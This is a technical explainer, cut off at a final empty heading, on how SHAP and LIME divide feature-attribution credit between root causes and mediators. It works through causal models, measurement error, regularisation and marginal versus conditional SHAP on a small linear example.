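# Do SHAP and LIME credit proximate mediators instead of root causes? How the methods divide credit and how to test them

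## What SHAP and LIME compute, and what proximate and root causes are

SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. Both give each input feature a score, called a feature attribution, that indicates how much it contributed to the model's output. An attribution can be local (about one case) or global (about a whole dataset). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their general forms, both methods treat the model as a black box. They run it on altered inputs and compute attributions from the changes in its output.

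Suppose a hospital uses a model to score patients' risk of stroke from inputs that include daily salt intake and blood pressure. Salt raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. If the explanation of a high score gives nearly all the credit to blood pressure, a doctor may conclude that salt hardly matters, even though eating less of it might help the patient most. Whether SHAP and LIME divide credit this way, and whether it is an error when they do, depends on what their attributions measure and which kind of cause the doctor has in mind.

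### Causes, mediators and effects

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, write the equation for a variable $X$ as $X = f_X(\mathrm{pa}_X, U_X)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_X$ is the set of direct causes of $X$ (its "parents") and $U_X$ is its noise, which is independent of the noise in every other equation. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its children gives the causal graph, and the arrows may not form a loop.

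Unlike ordinary regression equations, these equations have a direction. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside by replacing its equation with the constant x. This deletes the arrows that lead into X and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure changes the risk of stroke but not salt intake. Observing low blood pressure is different, because people with low readings also tend to eat less salt.

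In the hospital's data, salt intake is a root cause, a variable that starts a causal chain and has no causes among the measured features. Salt intake has causes too, but the hospital didn't record them. Which variables count as root causes therefore depends on the features measured, and if the hospital deleted the salt column, blood pressure could become a root cause. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. It is also a proximate variable, one causal step from the outcome. A confounder is a variable that affects both a feature and the outcome, as age affects both blood pressure and stroke, so the feature and the outcome are associated for reasons other than the feature's own effect.

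Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes three effects of one variable, $X$, on another, $Y$. The total effect is the change in $Y$ when we change $X$ and let everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change in $Y$ when we change $X$ and hold all other variables fixed. The indirect effect is the part that passes through mediators. It is harder to isolate because holding variables fixed cannot block the direct path from $X$ to $Y$. Pearl isolates it by keeping $X$ unchanged and giving the mediator the value it would have had if $X$ had changed.

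The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. In an example Pearl takes from the earlier literature, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. In a linear system, the direct effect is the coefficient on the arrow from the cause to the outcome, and the indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. Nonlinear systems have no single direct effect, because it can depend on the value at which one holds the mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect on this patient if aspirin is held at zero, its level without treatment, but it does have one if aspirin is held at some positive dose.

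### A small example with two opposite rankings

Three linear equations are enough to show the difficulty:

$$R = U_R, \qquad M = R + U_M, \qquad Y = M + 0.5R + U_Y$$

The noise terms are independent with mean 0, and $U_R$ and $U_M$ have variance 1. For example, $R$ could be salt intake, $M$ blood pressure and $Y$ stroke risk, all in arbitrary units. The term $0.5R$ would then be the harm salt does by routes other than blood pressure.

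To find the total effect of $R$, substitute the second equation into the third:

$$Y = (R + U_M) + 0.5R + U_Y = 1.5R + U_M + U_Y$$

Intervening to raise $R$ by one unit therefore raises $Y$ by 1.5. Intervening on $M$ replaces the second equation with a constant $m$ and leaves $R$ unchanged. Then $Y = m + 0.5R + U_Y$, so raising $M$ by one unit raises $Y$ by 1.0. The direct effects are the coefficients in the equation for $Y$.

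| Feature | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (root cause) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| M (mediator) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

$M$ is twice as important as $R$ by direct effect, but $R$ ranks first by total effect. An explainer that gives each feature a single number cannot reproduce both rankings.

$R$ also confounds the relation between $M$ and $Y$, because it affects both. A regression of $Y$ on $M$ alone has a slope of 1.25, although setting $M$ one unit higher raises $Y$ by only 1.0. The extra 0.25 comes from $R$, which tends to be high when $M$ is high.

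$R$'s lead in total effect depends a lot on the numbers chosen. $M$ has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. Per standard deviation, the total effects are nearly equal, at 1.5 for $R$ and 1.41 for $M$. Without the direct arrow from $R$ to $Y$, they would be 1.0 and 1.41. In a linear chain with no such arrow, the root cause's total effect per standard deviation can never exceed the mediator's, because the mediator has all the variation it inherits from the root plus some of its own.

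Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for binary variables in *Probability of Root Cause*. They measure a cause's effect as the expected change in the outcome from switching the cause on rather than off, among cases that share the same evidence. If every path from an upstream cause to the outcome runs through a mediator, the upstream cause's effect cannot be larger in absolute size than the mediator's. The proof assumes no confounding and a technical independence condition on counterfactuals. Even a measure built entirely from causal effects can therefore favour the proximate variable, so a high score for a mediator does not by itself prove that an explainer is wrong.

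The structure of a causal chain doesn't determine which cause should get more credit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a pure chain, X → M → Y, and requires only that X and M get different scores. It gives M, the nearer cause, the larger score by convention, and says the reverse would be "equally principled".

### What SHAP computes

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the model's prediction for one case. The share of feature $i$ is

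$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one at a time in random order.

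With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{R\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{R,M\}) - v(\{M\})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is what $R$ adds when it enters before $M$, and the second is what it adds after $M$. SHAP averages these two amounts, which may differ a lot because a root cause and its mediator share information.

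The steps lead from the average prediction, $v(\varnothing)$, to the actual one, $v(F)$, in any order, so the shares add up exactly to the difference between them. This property is called completeness or efficiency; Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. Because the total is fixed for a given prediction, when there are two features, giving more credit to $M$ means giving equally less to $R$.

Completeness also prevents an explainer from reporting total effects. Take the best predictor in the example, $f = M + 0.5R$, and a case with $R = 1$ and $M = 1$. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction for this case is 1.5, so the credits must add up to 1.5. Multiplying each value by its total effect gives 1.5 for $R$ and 1.0 for $M$, which add up to 2.5. The excess of 1.0 is the effect of $R$ that passes through $M$, which is counted twice, so the explainer needs a rule for assigning it to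 $R$ or $M$.

That rule lies in $v(S)$, specifically in what it means to remove a feature. A model trained on salt intake and blood pressure needs both numbers to produce a score. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, that work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results. Some put in a default value, such as zero, while others train a separate model for every subset of features. To remove a patient's blood pressure, SHAP keeps the patient's salt intake, fills in many plausible blood pressures, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs.

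Marginal SHAP draws plausible values for the missing features without regard to the features that are present, while conditional SHAP draws them from their distribution given those features. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with local accuracy, consistency and missingness. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if its contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs are. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. The theorem applies only once the method of removal is fixed, so it can't be used to choose one, even though the scores for a causal chain depend heavily on that choice.

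The calculation can be slow because thirty features have more than a billion subsets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) introduced an exact and much faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, which made it practical to explain every row of a large dataset. These local scores can then be combined into a global ranking. In SHAP's *bar plot* documentation, a feature's global importance is the mean of its absolute SHAP values over all samples. Taking absolute values prevents a feature's positive contributions for some people from cancelling out its negative contributions for others.

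The average also hides large effects that occur in only a few patients. Suppose a laboratory result has a SHAP value of 10 for one patient in a hundred and −0.1 for each of the rest. Its mean absolute value is about 0.2, so it ranks below a feature that moves every patient's score by 0.5. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues saw this pattern in a model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, where some medical measurements ranked low overall but had very large effects for a few individuals. A root cause may therefore rank near the bottom of a bar chart because a mediator received its credit, or because it matters greatly but rarely, and readers cannot tell which from the chart alone.

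### What LIME computes

LIME replaces the model $f$, in the neighbourhood of one case $x$, with a model simple enough for a person to read:

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\Bigl\{\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,\bigl[f(z_k) - g(z'_k)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)\Bigr\}$$

$G$ is the family of permitted explanations, in practice linear models, and $g^{*}$ is the member that LIME selects. LIME makes $N$ altered copies of $x$, written $z_1$ to $z_N$, and runs $f$ on each one. The simple model $g$ takes as input $z'_k$, a record of which parts of $x$ the copy $z_k$ keeps. The sum measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ by adding up the squared gaps between their outputs on these copies, each multiplied by a weight $w_k$ that shrinks as the copy gets further from $x$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any $g$ with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, so at most $K$ features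 appear in the explanation. The coefficients of $g^{*}$ are the attributions. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression computes Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights and no complexity penalty, and that LIME's usual choices violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The way LIME generates its altered copies also matters when one feature causes another.

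### Three questions behind one chart

Someone reading a SHAP or LIME chart may want to know which inputs the model uses, what would change the outcome in the world, or where a fault began. These questions can have different answers for the same case.

An auditor who asks whether a loan model uses postcodes is asking about a piece of software. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, regardless of how the true features affect one another outside the computer. On this view, if a stroke-risk model ignores salt and uses only blood pressure, salt should get a score of zero, even if it caused every high blood pressure reading in the hospital.

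Someone who plans to act needs to know what would change the outcome in the world. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, simulates customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. SHAP correctly showed that the model predicted more renewals among customers who reported more bugs. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal less likely. Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs, but they renew anyway. A finance team can still rely on the model's forecasts, but an engineering team would be wrong to conclude that adding bugs would increase renewals. Someone who can set one variable and must let the rest follow needs that variable's total effect, which is 1.5 for $R$ and 1.0 for $M$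 in the small example.

Some researchers want an explanation of the prediction to also respect causes in the world. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do not separate the model's inputs from the real features. In one of their examples, the season affects the temperature, which affects how many people rent bicycles, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. They hold that the season should get credit for the prediction because it acts through the temperature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum would give it none. The two sides can agree on the model and the data but still disagree about whether an explanation should cover only the model's computation or also the real-world causes of its inputs.

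The question of where a fault began concerns a single abnormal case. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure how unexpected each variable's value is given its parents, then divide the target's abnormality among its ancestors. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, also look for the variable whose own noise or mechanism is abnormal. They recover each variable's noise by subtracting the value expected given its parents from the observed value.

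Two patients in the small example both have $M = 3$. One has $R = 0$, so the noise in $M$ must be 3, which is three standard deviations from normal, and the trouble began at $M$. The other has $R = 3$, which fully accounts for $M$, so the trouble began at $R$. Both patients have the same causal graph, with $R$ at the start of the chain.

Engineers and statisticians use "root cause" for both the start of a causal chain and the place where a fault began, and Lu and colleagues attribute much confusion to conflating such ideas. Their example is a patient with an unhealthy diet, heart disease and high blood pressure. In the general population, diet affects the heart and heart disease affects blood pressure. But if this patient would have developed heart disease on any diet, changing the diet would not have changed the blood pressure, and the heart disease may be the root cause. In another patient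 with the same three findings, the diet may have started the chain. Lu and colleagues therefore define root causes for individuals. A variable is a root cause only if it makes a difference to that person's outcome and no other variable affects the outcome through it.

Here "root cause" means only a variable at the start of a chain, with no causes among the measured features. A "fault source" is the variable whose own mechanism or noise went wrong in a particular case. It can be any variable in the graph, including a mediator.

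## Why a trained model relies on the variables nearest the outcome

SHAP and LIME explain a model after training has fixed how strongly its output depends on each input. A root cause may therefore get a low score because the model hardly uses it, and a model can often predict just as accurately without using root causes.

### Screening off

Suppose that in the small example $R$ affects $Y$ only through $M$, so that $Y = M + U_Y$. Raising $R$ by one unit still raises $Y$ by one unit, but once $M is known, $R$ doesn't help predict $Y$. A patient with $M = 2$ has an expected $Y$ of 2, whether $R$ was 0 or 3. Statisticians say that $M$ screens off $R$ from $Y$, meaning that $R$ and $Y$ are independent given $M$.

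The same holds in any structural causal model with independent noise terms. Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. If the features include all the outcome's direct causes and none of its effects, an ideal predictor can ignore every cause further upstream.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) works through a longer chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1. $Y$ has variance 4. On its own, $X_1$ explains 1 unit of that variance, $X_2$ explains 2 and $X_3$ explains 3. Adding $X_1$ and $X_2$ to a model that already has $X_3$ explains no more. The two upstream variables are useful predictors that become redundant only because $X_3$ is also in the data.

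Zheng and Raskutti also prove, more generally, that a subset of features predicts as well as the full set if and only if the outcome is independent of the remaining features given that subset. They assume a loss function that only the true probabilities minimise and a family of models flexible enough to contain the ideal predictor.

In the full example, $R$ also affects $Y$ directly, so $M$ does not completely screen off $R$ from $Y$. The ideal predictor, $M + 0.5R$, weights $R$ only by its direct effect, because the value of $M$ already includes the effect of $R$ that passes through $M$.

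### The Markov blanket

A Markov blanket of the outcome is a set of features that screens off all the others. The smallest such set is the Markov boundary, though many writers call this the blanket too. In *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, Ma and Tourani (2020) write that the boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, provided the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that they contain only the independences the graph implies.

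The boundary is also the smallest set of features that allows the best possible predictions, but only under two conditions. The learning algorithm must be able to approximate any conditional distribution, and the performance measure must reach its maximum only when the predicted probabilities are exactly right. Accuracy doesn't meet the second condition. A feature that moves a patient's risk from 60% to 90% belongs to the boundary, but the yes-or-no prediction is "yes" either way, so a model tuned for accuracy could ignore it.

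Because the boundary includes effects, the variable nearest the outcome need not be a cause at all. Martin and Haufe give an example in which the outcome $Y$ is diabetes and the features are blood glucose, $G$, and the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast, $C$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Neither feature causes diabetes here, but both belong to the boundary. Diabetes raises glucose by 40. Among patients with the same diabetes status, glucose has a standard deviation of about 14, which falls to 10 among those who also ate the same breakfast. The breakfast record makes the glucose reading more informative, even though breakfast on its own carries no information about diabetes. (Such a feature is a suppressor.)

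Zheng and Raskutti rule out cases like this by assuming that the outcome causes none of the features, an assumption they call standard in machine learning. Medical data often violate it, because symptoms and test results are effects of the disease the model predicts.

### Measurement error can reverse the ranking

$M$ screens off $R$ only if the model has $M$ itself. A hospital has a reading of blood pressure, which differs from the patient's usual pressure. Suppose it records $M' = M + E$, where the error $E$ has mean 0 and variance $s^2$ and is independent of everything else. The best predictor must now estimate $M$ from $M'$ and $R$ together:

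$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid R, M'] = R + \lambda\,(M' - R), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

Since $M = R + U_M$, the value of $R$ provides a first guess at $M$. The reading departs from that guess by $U_M + E$, and $\lambda$ is the share of this departure's variance that comes from $U_M$, the part that is real. Substituting the estimate into the equation for $Y$ gives

$$\hat{Y} = \lambda M' + (1.5 - \lambda)R$$

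With normally distributed noise this is the best predictor of any kind; otherwise it is the best linear one.

| Variance of the error in M | Weight on the recorded M | Weight on R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Measurement error with a variance of 1 changes $M + 0.5R$ to $0.5M' + R$, which swaps the two weights. The weights are equal when the error variance is one third. At a variance of 1, $R$ also has the larger weight per standard deviation, 1.0 compared with 0.87 for the reading $M'$. The causal system has not changed, and the true $M$ still has twice the direct effect of $R$.

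For other coefficients, let $M = aR + U_M$, where $U_M$ has variance $\tau^2$, and let $Y = bM + cR + U_Y$. Then

$$\hat{Y} = b\lambda\,M' + \bigl[c + ab(1-\lambda)\bigr]R, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

$R$'s weight is its direct effect, $c$, plus the fraction $1-\lambda$ of its indirect effect, $ab$. This weight approaches $R$'s total effect as the error grows. Statisticians call $\lambda$ the attenuation factor. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* defines it for a single predictor as the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances, and extends it to several predictors by conditioning on the others. The formula therefore uses $\tau^2$, the variance $M$ has left once $R$ is known (1 in the example), rather than $M$'s full variance of 2.

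In a pure chain, $c$ is 0, but $R$ still gets a weight of $ab(1-\lambda)$, so any random error in measuring the mediator prevents it from fully screening off $R$. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* derives the same result for genetic data, where a gene variant affects one trait and that trait affects another. If the first trait is measured with random error, the variant stays associated with the second trait even given the measured value of the first, but a change of scale alone does not have this effect.

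Error in $R$ has the opposite effect. If the hospital recorded $M$ exactly and $R$ with an error of variance 1, the best predictor would be about $1.17M + 0.17R'$, where $R'$ is the recorded value of $R$. Which variable gains weight therefore depends on which one people measure better. A food diary probably records salt intake less accurately than a cuff measures blood pressure, which would favour the mediator. In other fields, the mediator may be harder to measure. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* gives psychological scales, educational tests and self-reported substance use as examples. A model that predicts illness from age and a questionnaire about stress may rely on age partly because the questionnaire is noisy.

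### Finite data, penalties and greedy splits

Even with perfect measurements, it may be hard to tell from a limited dataset which division of weight is better. If $U_Y$ in the example has variance 4, the ideal predictor has a mean squared error of 4. Dropping $R$ and using $1.25M$ raises the error to only 4.125, and equal weights, $0.75M + 0.75R$, raise it to about 4.06. On a test set of 100 patients, the gap of 0.125 between the ideal predictor and the one without $R$ is smaller than its standard error, about 0.14 if the noise is normal. The details of the training method can then determine how much weight $R$ gets.

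One such detail is regularisation, which penalises large coefficients to reduce overfitting. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Two coefficients of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single coefficient of 1, so L2 spreads weight over features that carry similar information. The sum of absolute values is the same in both cases, so L1 doesn't favour spreading the weight, and it tends to remove features altogether.

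The coefficients in the table minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty of strength 0.5 (for L2, the strength multiplies half the sum of the squared coefficients). They are calculated for unlimited data, so only the penalty causes the differences.

| Penalty | Pure chain: M, R | With the direct arrow: M, R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0.50 |
| L2 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.45 |
| L1 | 0.75, 0 | 1.00, 0 |

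In the pure chain, L2 gives weight to a root cause that adds no information. With the direct arrow, L1 removes the root cause despite its own effect on the outcome. Analysts commonly rescale both features to the same variance first, which changes the numbers, but L1 still removes $R$ before $M$ as the penalty grows.

Decision trees grow greedily. At each step, the algorithm picks the split that most reduces the error, without looking ahead. If it splits on $M$ first, much of the information in $R$ is already used up. *Boosted decision trees in the era of new physics* (2021), a particle-physics study, notes that, as a result, removing one feature can make another suddenly rise in importance.

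Greedy choice doesn't always favour the proximate variable. In an example from Ma and Tourani, a variable $C$ with four values causes both $A$ and $B$, which directly cause the outcome. The outcome is likely to be 1 when $A$ and $B$ agree and 0 when they differ. Either $A$ or $B$ alone predicts the outcome with 52.5% accuracy, compared with 82% for $C$ alone and 90% for $A$ and $B$ together. A tree that chooses one split at a time would therefore start with $C$, the indirect cause, although $C$ adds nothing once a model has both $A$ and $B$.

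Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how well current methods separate useful features from redundant ones. They simulated datasets of 200 or 1,000 rows with 10 or 50 features. Some features were proxies, which correlated with a variable in the equation that generated the outcome but were not in the equation themselves. For prediction, such a proxy is like a root cause that affects the outcome through a perfectly measured mediator. They refitted each model with one feature removed at a time and ranked the features by how much the error grew.

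For linear and threshold outcomes, the top of this ranking contained on average 94–99% of the features that belonged there. This held for both boosted trees and tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take labelled rows as context. When the outcome depended only on products of features, the figure was 79–83%. It fell further in one setting with 50 features and correlations of 0.9, to about 75% for boosted trees and to 67% and 57% for the two foundation models, even with 1,000 rows. These figures concern what a learning method loses without a feature, but a single fitted model may still use a proxy it doesn't need.

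### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

Many different models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. According to *VAR* (2025), theoretical work has found that finite data inevitably leave several models indistinguishably good, and that noise makes the Rashomon set larger.

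*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) measured the effect of the L2 penalty by fitting logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but different genes had the highest SHAP scores. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong penalties and in none under weak ones, while CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits under strong penalties and 87 under weak ones. The paper's SHAP calculation has no randomness for this type of model, so the differences in scores came from the models. The experiment did not use a causal graph of the genes, so it doesn't establish whether stronger penalties favour causes nearer to the outcome or further from it.

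In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) compared several types of model on data about criminal defendants. They measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much worse the model predicted. Among near-optimal sparse decision trees, the importance of two yes-or-no features based on the number of prior offences ranged from none to the highest of any feature. One of these features had an importance near 0 or near 1 in most of the trees, but mostly between 0.25 and 0.6 in a set that also included boosted trees and neural networks. Ewald and colleagues warn that a set of near-optimal models, called a Rashomon set, can mislead if its best model predicts poorly, as happened with the trees on some of their datasets.

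The best model can rank features differently from other models that perform almost as well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but 0.02 and −0.22 on two others. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised agreement to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64. A root cause may therefore score low in one model only because of which good model the analyst happened to train.

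### When a model's response equals a direct effect

A simple way to measure a model's reliance on an input is to change that input, hold the others fixed and record the change in the output. Cheng, Xu and colleagues call this the model intervention effect in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) and ask when it corresponds to a causal effect in the world.

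The reasoning starts from the structural equation $Y = f_Y(\mathrm{pa}_Y, U_Y)$. Suppose that the features include all the direct causes, $\mathrm{pa}_Y$, and none of $Y$'s effects, and that the noise $U_Y$ is independent of the features. Then the average outcome among people who happen to have the feature values $x$ equals the average outcome if someone had set those values:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$$

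A model that reproduces the left-hand side exactly also gives the right-hand side. Changing one feature while holding the others fixed then changes the model's output by that feature's direct effect. The model must also be accurate at the changed inputs, so these should be combinations that can occur in the data.

According to Cheng and colleagues' theorem, a feature's average response is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause, provided that these conditions hold and the data are faithful to the graph. An indirect cause gets exactly zero, however large its total effect. However, a direct cause can also have an average response of zero if it raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others. Looking at the responses case by case would reveal such a cause.

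Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem on random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, using 10,000 simulated rows for each. When the data included every variable, the match between the features with non-zero responses and the direct causes was typically 93–99%. The match fell when they hid direct causes that had no measured causes and no measured effects besides $Y$. For logistic regression on the smallest graphs, it was 83% with two hidden causes and 70% with six, while the model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%. In principle, a hidden cause that is independent of every feature only adds noise to $Y$, so much of this decline may occur because effects are harder to estimate when the outcome is noisier.

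A badly measured mediator is a different kind of hidden cause, because the recorded features are related to it. In the small example with an error variance of 1, the model's prediction changes by 1.0 per unit of $R$, whose direct effect is 0.5. It also changes by 0.5 per unit of the recorded $M'$, although changing a number in a hospital's records does not affect the patient. Cheng and colleagues call $M'$ a proxy of the hidden cause and $R$ its activator, and accept both as stand-ins for it. A non-zero change in the prediction is still a clue that the true $M$ matters, but its size no longer measures a direct effect.

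Two equally accurate models can also respond very differently to the same variable. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on data simulated from a network of car-insurance variables, and both predicted the cost of a claim with 98.6% accuracy. In that network, an accident affects the cost through the damage to the car. The average response to "severe accident" was 0.015 in the logistic regression and 0.173 in the random forest, so the random forest relied far more on this upstream cause. Part of the gap may come from the test. Each level of accident severity had its own yes-or-no column, so switching one column on without changing the others can produce an accident that is both severe and mild. The training data contained no such record, so the models' accuracy does not constrain what they predict for it.

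## How SHAP divides credit along a causal chain

For the same trained model and patient, SHAP can rank a root cause above or below its mediator, depending on how it fills in the features it treats as missing.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

To compute $v(\{R\})$ for a patient with $R = 1$, marginal SHAP takes a set of background patients, overwrites each one's $R$ with 1, leaves each one's $M$ alone and averages the model's outputs. Conditional SHAP averages only over the values of $M$ that occur among patients who really have $R = 1$. In symbols,

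$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for this patient's values of the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing features, which vary from patient to patient. Marginal SHAP breaks the link between known and missing features. In the version Janzing and colleagues defend, the missing features stay linked to one another because their values all come from the same background patient.

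Conditional SHAP is harder to compute because, with a dozen known features, the data may contain no other patient who shares all twelve values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways around this: giving more weight to similar patients, assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, and training a neural network to generate plausible values. Each method produces an estimate, so two implementations of conditional SHAP can give different scores for the same model and patient.

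### Both versions on the small example

Suppose the noise is normal and the ideal predictor, $f = M + 0.5R$, is applied to a patient with $R = 1$ and $M = 1$. Both versions start from the average prediction, 0, when no features are known and end at the actual prediction, 1.5, when both features are known. They differ when only one feature is known.

If only $R$ is known, marginal SHAP uses the average $M$ in the whole population, which is 0, and gets an expected output of 0.5. Conditional SHAP uses the average $M$ among patients with $R = 1$, which is 1, and gets 1.5. If only $M$ is known, marginal SHAP uses the population average of $R$, which is 0, and gets 1.0. Conditional SHAP uses the average $R$ among patients with $M = 1$. This is 0.5 because $R$ and $U_M$ have equal variance, so each accounts for half of $M$ on average. The expected output is therefore $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$.

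| Known features | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| M | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| R and M | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Putting these values into the two-feature formula gives the marginal scores

$$\phi_R = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1.0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_M = \tfrac12(1.0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 0.5) = 1.0$$

and the conditional scores

$$\phi_R = \tfrac12(1.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1.25) = 0.875, \qquad \phi_M = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1.5) = 0.625$$

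Marginal SHAP gives the mediator twice the credit of the root cause, while conditional SHAP ranks the root cause first. Neither version gives $R$ its total effect of 1.5.

In marginal SHAP, the order in which the features enter does not matter here, because $R$ adds 0.5 and $M$ adds 1.0 either way. Chen and colleagues note that for any linear model, the marginal score of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from its mean. This score equals a direct effect only if training produced the right coefficient. When the hospital measures $M$ with an error of variance 1, the best predictor is $0.5M' + R$, and a patient with $R = M' = 1$ gets marginal scores of 1.0 for $R$ and 0.5 for $M'$. The L1-penalized model in the last section had coefficients of 1.00 for $M$ and 0 for $R$, so marginal SHAP would give $R$ a score of 0, although $R$ has a direct effect on $Y$.

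In conditional SHAP, $R$ adds 1.5 if it enters first but only 0.25 if it enters second. The 1.5 is the total effect of $R$. Because $R$ has no causes in the graph, patients observed with $R = 1$ have the same average $M$ as patients whose $R$ was set to 1 by an intervention. The 1.25 for $M$ is the regression slope from the first section, not a causal effect. Conditional SHAP therefore gives $R$ some credit that passes through $M$, and gives $M$ some credit that is due to confounding by $R$.

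The conditional ranking also varies between patients. For any values of $R$ and $M$, the same steps give

$$\phi_R = R - 0.125M, \qquad \phi_M = 1.125M - 0.5R$$

A patient with $R = 0$ and $M = 1$ gets −0.125 for $R$ and 1.125 for $M$. The score for $R$ is negative even though $R$ is exactly average and its coefficient in the model is positive. This is because the expected value of $R$ given $M = 1$ is 0.5, so learning that $R$ is 0 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1.0.

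The patient with $R = M = 1$ is a favourable case for the root cause, because $M$ has exactly the value that $R$ predicts. Most patients' blood pressure differs from the value $R$ predicts, and $M$ gets the credit or blame for the difference. Averaging the absolute scores over the whole population, as SHAP's bar plot does, gives 0.40 for $R$ and 1.13 for $M$ with marginal SHAP, and 0.71 and 1.03 with conditional SHAP. In this example, conditional SHAP narrows the mediator's lead but doesn't reverse it.

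### When the model uses only the mediator

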